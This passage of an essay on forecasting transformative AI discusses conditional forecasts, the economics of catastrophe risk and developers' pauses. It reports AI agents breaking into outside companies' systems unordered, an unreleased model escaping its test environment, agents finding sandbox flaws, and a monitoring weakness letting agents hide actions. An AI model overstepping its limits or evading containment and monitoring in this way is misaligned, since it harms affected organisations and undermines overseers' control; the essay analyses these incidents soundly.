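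Superhuman intelligence would limit forecasting less than Vinge suggested, because some relations don't depend on who makes the decisions. A factory run by a superhuman machine would still need energy, and cheap copying would still push down the price of any worker that owners could copy, as Hanson argued. Population can also be forecast much further ahead than the leading method in AI.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought proposed a way to plan without knowing what future discoveries will be. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argued that AI able to do research could bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade or less. They asked readers to imagine the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 being made in the ten years after 1925. The first atomic bomb would then have come about eight months after the discovery of fission, while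 governments and voters still thought at their normal speed.

The two authors gave examples of possible inventions, but their advice doesn't depend on which ones arrive. They listed decisions that any fast progress would force on people, such as who may claim resources in space and what rights digital minds should have. Planners can leave a decision until later if AI will be able to help with it before it becomes urgent, but they have to start now if the chance to act will pass before AI can help.

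This is the steady-rate baseline with research going ten times as fast. Suppose again, as in the earlier formula, that an upsetting discovery comes once in fifty years of normal research and takes seven years to have an effect. Only a discovery in the first three years can then upset an ordinary ten-year forecast, and the chance of that is about 6 percent. If research goes ten times as fast, the chance rises to 45 percent. If the lag also shrinks tenfold, the chance rises to 84 percent.

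The last figure depends on the lag, where MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument is weaker. Thinking faster doesn't make a building go up faster or show sooner whether a pill prevents heart attacks. AI may shorten some of these delays, for instance by choosing better drugs to test, but probably not all by the same amount. If a century's worth of ideas arrived in a decade, daily life could easily change by only twenty or thirty years' worth in that time, because the remaining ideas would still need factories and trials.

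This makes the health ministry's assumption about the years after 2036 the weaker of its two. Relying on existing treatments until 2036 is still fairly safe, because AI cannot make patients in a drug trial age faster. But to project the past rate of discovery beyond 2036, the ministry now has to add a condition: "We assume that AI will not greatly speed up the discovery of heart drugs before 2045." If it doesn't believe that, it can repeat its calculation with several times the past rate after 2036 and see how many of the six theaters it would still want.

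## Forecasting transformative AI: assumptions about catastrophe and misuse

The health ministry could set nuclear war aside because demand for heart surgery has no effect on the chance of war. Forecasters of AI can't separate benefits from dangers so easily, since the same capabilities produce both. AI that could find heart drugs ten times as fast might also help someone attack the computers in the ministry's hospitals, or alarm governments so much that they stopped the research.

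### The conditions behind four forecasts

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) calculated how AI might affect the American economy by 2030. They divided the economy into tasks and varied how many of them AI performs and how much more productive it makes people. Output in 2030 is 1.6 percent higher than it would be without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3 percent higher in the substantial scenario and 32 percent higher in the extreme scenario. In the extreme scenario, the economy is also growing by 15 percent a year, and nearly one in five office and professional workers is unemployed.

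Korinek and colleagues wrote that the scenarios are not predictions and attached no probabilities to them. They left out catastrophic risks, politics, recessions, financial crises and rapid progress in robotics. They also left out some of the ways AI could speed up its own development, so their figures for faster discovery are probably too low. Gizmodo complained that the outcomes missing from the chart were as noteworthy as those on it. Such omissions are common. *GATE* (2025), another model of growth under AI, has components for computing power, automation and investment, but none for catastrophe.

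Expert surveys often ask respondents to assume that no disaster occurs. Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked AI researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2023, it told them to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" (quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI Impacts Survey*). It also told them to think about "feasibility, not adoption", so their dates don't account for disaster or society's response.

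The median answer in 2023 was 2047. In the next round, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, it was 2042, according to Portfolio's Hungarian report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). A 10 percent chance of a disruption that would delay such machines past 2042 would lower the overall chance by that year from 50 to 45 percent. The wording of the question changes the forecast far more. When AI Impacts asked when all occupations could be automated, the median was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) found a similar gap, of more than 69 years, in the 2023 round.

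The same researchers gave a median chance of 10 percent that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. This is consistent with the dates they gave, because a disaster caused by the machines would come after the machines arrive. Someone could expect the machines in 2042 and a disaster in 2045, and a forecast of employment in 2050 would have to allow for both.

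The AI Futures Project's later forecasts in 2026 are instead conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. Anyone who expects companies or governments to deliberately slow it down should therefore expect later dates than the project gives.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the widest range of forecasts. According to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), more than a hundred experts contributed to it, under a mandate from the countries that attended a 2023 summit in Britain. In a passage that the law firm Wiggin quotes, the report states that progress to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or "accelerate dramatically". This is a fair summary of expert disagreement, but almost no outcome could prove it wrong.

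| Published forecast | What it means with its condition |
|---|---|
| Output 32 percent higher in 2030 | The gain over an economy without AI, if AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and no catastrophe, recession or political resistance intervenes |
| Machines better at every task by 2042 | An even chance that this will be possible, if nothing seriously disrupts science, whether or not anyone allows it |
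| Automated coder by about mid-2028 | Kokotajlo's even-odds date, if developers go as fast as the technology permits |
| Progress to 2030 slows, continues or accelerates | Experts can't rule out any of the three, and give no odds |

### Dangerous capability and actual use

Developers now report that some of their models are dangerous. In February 2026 OpenAI treated a model as "High" for cyber attack for the first time, as a precaution. In September it placed GPT-6 Astra at "Critical", the top level of its scale, and let only a small group of testers use the model's full hacking abilities. Restricting a product loses the company sales, so these ratings are good evidence that it takes the danger seriously. They are weaker evidence of how much damage an attacker could do, because OpenAI wrote the scale and rated its own models.

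The gap between written advice and practical results is easier to see in biology. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, scored the feasibility of AI-written laboratory protocols. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*, scores for bacteria and viruses passed the institute's threshold of five out of ten during 2025, and those for bacteria were close to nine by 2026. But a good protocol doesn't give a beginner the manual skill to carry it out or the experience to notice when something has gone wrong.

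Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks in a randomized trial published in February 2026. About half could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. People with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

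The trial is good evidence that the AI of mid-2025 didn't turn most novices into competent biologists. It can't rule out a smaller effect, because so few people finished in either group. The researchers would have needed more than 300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate. They estimated that AI could have made success on a typical task anywhere from about a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely. They also didn't test trained biologists, who might gain more from the same advice, and developers have since released much stronger models.

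Criminals and governments have already used AI for cyber attacks. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand money from them. That November, it reported that what it believed was a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about thirty targets and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work in this second campaign, though Claude's output sometimes presented public information as secrets it had found.

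These reports show that a forecaster can't assume people won't use AI for ordinary cyber attacks. They don't show how common such attacks are, because a company can see only what people do with its own models and will miss those who hide their purpose well. They also don't show how many of the attacks would have happened without AI, which a forecaster would need to know for Gilfillan's subtraction.

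Nobody is known to have used AI to kill large numbers of people. This may be because few people want to, or because the most capable models refuse dangerous requests or are closed to the public. Those restrictions may not last. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts Chinese models six to twelve months behind American ones, and Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download and modify. A forecaster who relies on restricted access in a forecast to 2030 therefore has to explain what will protect people once similar abilities are freely available.

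### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Governments have gone decades without using nuclear weapons partly because few of them had the weapons, everyone would know if one of them used a bomb, and an attacker could expect retaliation.

The first condition holds for building the most advanced AI but not for using it. Training a leading model costs so much that only a few companies do it, although Amodei already speaks of "a sizable number of actors" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Governments kept their bombs, but AI companies sell millions of people access to their models. A thief can also copy a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it processes information) without removing the original. Anthropic has set up restricted computing clusters to make such theft harder.

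The second condition mostly fails, and a taboo is hard to maintain if nobody can tell who has broken it. Seismographs anywhere in the world can detect a large nuclear test, but a company may not know what its own AI has done. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists recent incidents. In September 2026 Google disclosed, only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked, that its Gemini AI had broken into three companies' systems the previous May. Anthropic discovered three break-ins by Claude when its staff went back over 141,000 test runs. The research lab Transluce found attempts to enter a Canadian government website that resembled the behavior of OpenAI's agents, but it couldn't confidently say whose they were.

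Deterrence works against some users of AI. A government can threaten to retaliate for an attack on its power grid whether people or AI carry it out. The threat is weaker against criminals who hide their identity. The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, much as Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The channel could keep an accident from starting a war, but it won't stop an individual from misusing AI.

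The comparison therefore supports assuming that one major government won't openly use AI to attack another, since retaliation would be likely. It gives much less support for assuming that no small group will misuse AI. Bostrom's imaginary bomb, which anyone could make from glass and metal, is a better comparison for that case.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

Deterrence and taboos influence people deciding whether to attack, but in the incidents of 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) entered outside computers without any person having decided to attack. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, during a test of their hacking ability. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, adds that the researchers running the test didn't know about the break-in. Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed break-ins by their own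 models during testing. KTVU lists eight affected outside organizations, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than a hundred organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

A forecaster therefore needs two assumptions, while Davis needed only one in 1960. The first is that no person will choose to use AI for the worst things it makes possible, and evidence about human restraint is relevant only to this assumption. The second is that no AI system will do those things without a person choosing them.

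Nuclear weapons posed a milder form of the second problem because they could go off by accident, so engineers fitted them with locks and safety devices. Developers also try to contain their agents by cutting them off from the internet and monitoring what they do, but agents, unlike bombs, can look for ways around these restrictions. When OpenAI instructed teams of agents to try to escape from their restricted environments, the agents found previously unknown flaws. METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI safety, found further weaknesses in a review earlier in 2026, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all of those weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

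These incidents are good evidence that agents will sometimes exceed their instructions and that companies may be slow to notice, but they aren't enough to estimate a rate of catastrophe. They involved stolen access and data, and KTVU reports no deaths. Many also happened in tests where the model's task was to hack something, which is not how most customers use models. To estimate the rate of catastrophe from the number of break-ins, a forecaster would need to know what fraction of unauthorized actions could do enormous harm, and no one has data on that.

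### Developers who slow down

Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake and assume that people will watch a danger grow without doing anything about it. The events of 2026 are a first test of this assumption:

- In August OpenAI paused some of its training and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model had escaped its test environment, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.
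- In September it paused training of its most capable models again, after one of them gained limited access to the internet. Training resumed on October 1, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* gives the length of the pause as 11 days.
- Also in September, it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns about unauthorized behavior.
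- On November 30 Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, it also paused the general release of new advanced models.

Amodei said that no incident had caused Anthropic's six-week delay of its latest frontier model. He had argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that developers should slow down so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". In November he moved more than a hundred additional employees to safety projects and said he might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

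So the condition that development goes as fast as is technically feasible no longer holds exactly, but the pauses were short. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 129 days, a six-week delay sets progress back by about a third of a doubling, which leaves task length about 20 percent below the trend. Even that is an upper estimate for Anthropic, because UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and will make up part of the lost time. A single delay of this length hardly matters to a forecast whose author has moved the date by more than a year in response to new evidence.

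One company's delay also has a limited effect on the field. Suppose the leader is three months ahead of its nearest rival and stops for six months. The rival catches up after three and carries on, so the most advanced AI arrives about three months late instead of six. Amodei says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. OpenAI complained that its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). Investors may be more tolerant than companies fear. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the pause, though one day's price is weak evidence.

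A rule that applies to every new model would have a much larger effect. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a newly trained AI to research future models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants a law requiring all leading companies to wait 60 to 90 days whenever a new model is much more capable. The effect depends on how fast development would otherwise be:

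| Time to build each model | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 194 days | 270 days |
| 30 days | 44 days | 120 days |

If each model takes 180 days to develop, a 90-day wait reduces the number of models a year by a third. If AI speeds up research so that a model takes only 30 days, the same wait reduces the number by three-quarters. This calculation somewhat exaggerates the effect, because researchers could keep working with the older model during the wait. Still, a law requiring this wait would slow development most when forecasts like *AI 2027* predict it will be fastest.

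Nobody knows whether governments will pass such a law. Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, and he still considers it infeasible and undesirable to stop AI development. On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for limits on how much more intelligent than people AI may become, but he described this as a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot. A forecaster could reasonably expect more short pauses after serious incidents, since OpenAI has already made two, but there is no recorded example yet of a long halt or of several rivals stopping together.

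GPT-6.1 Astra could not change any customer's job while OpenAI withheld its release, so a forecast of employment should use release dates. A forecast of danger should start earlier, when a company first runs a model, because an unreleased OpenAI model escaped before the company's August pause.

Precautions also make estimates of the chance of catastrophe harder to interpret. Amodei objects to treating AI as having a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He has a commercial reason to say that careful companies can make AI safe, but the logical point is correct. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton as saying that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". Two people who accept that figure may still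 disagree, because one may mean the risk if developers carry on as they are, and the other the risk after the precautions that such a warning might prompt.

### Whether to include catastrophe in a forecast of jobs or growth

A labor department choosing how many nurses and electricians to train by 2030 has as strong a case for leaving catastrophe out of its forecast as Davis's school board had. If Hinton's 10 percent is spread evenly over ten years, the probability for the first four years is about 4 percent. A forecast that excludes catastrophe still covers the other 96 percent, and errors about how quickly companies adopt AI are likely to be much larger than the error from this omission.

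Some definitions of catastrophe include many events that would barely change a growth forecast. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has publicized a survey in which 272 experts gave a 21.5 percent chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm by 2030. NDTV Profit reports that the survey defined such harm as mass casualties or losses above $100 billion. A loss of $100 billion is about a third of one percent of annual US output, far less than the difference between any two of Korinek's scenarios. Treating the 21.5 percent as the chance that a growth forecast will fail would therefore greatly exaggerate that risk.

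Hinton added that "nobody knows how to estimate" the chance of extinction. Including such an estimate in a wage forecast would make the forecast harder to interpret without clarifying the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this by asking separately how likely AI is to kill at least a tenth of the world's people.

The argument against leaving catastrophe out of all three scenarios is that doing so favors the extreme one most. In that scenario, AI raises output by 32 percent but is also the most likely to escape control or help an attacker. A reader who compares only the growth figures will miss this danger and see the fastest path as the best. The extreme scenario is also the most likely to provoke a halt to AI development, and Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) lists demands to pause AI among the things the model omits.

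Simply multiplying the gain by the chance of survival doesn't solve this. By that method, a 32 percent gain in output would justify a 24 percent chance of extinction, since 1.32 × 0.76 is about 1. Few people would accept such a bet, because an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has plenty and a dead person can't spend any. A better rule is

*highest acceptable risk = value of the gain / (value of life + value of the gain)*

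Suppose a person values a year of life at six times what they spend in it. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, a permanent 32 percent raise is worth about 0.28 on a scale where a year of life is worth 6. The highest acceptable risk is then 0.28/6.28, or about 4 percent.

For larger gains, the risk a person would accept depends heavily on how quickly extra money loses its value. If AI would make everyone ten times as rich, the same person would accept a risk of up to 28 percent. Someone for whom each doubling of income is worth only half as much as the one before would accept about 13 percent. If AI made everyone a thousand times as rich, the figures would be 54 and 14 percent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which builds existential risk into a model of economic growth, likewise found its results "extremely sensitive" to how averse people are to risk. This sensitivity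 is a reason to publish results for several degrees of risk aversion. Leaving the risk out amounts to assuming, without giving a reason, that it doesn't matter.

The labor department can use Korinek's scenarios as they stand, as long as it states what they exclude. A legislature deciding whether to require a 90-day wait also needs estimates of the chance of catastrophe in each scenario, with and without the law, because the law would change both growth and the chance of catastrophe.
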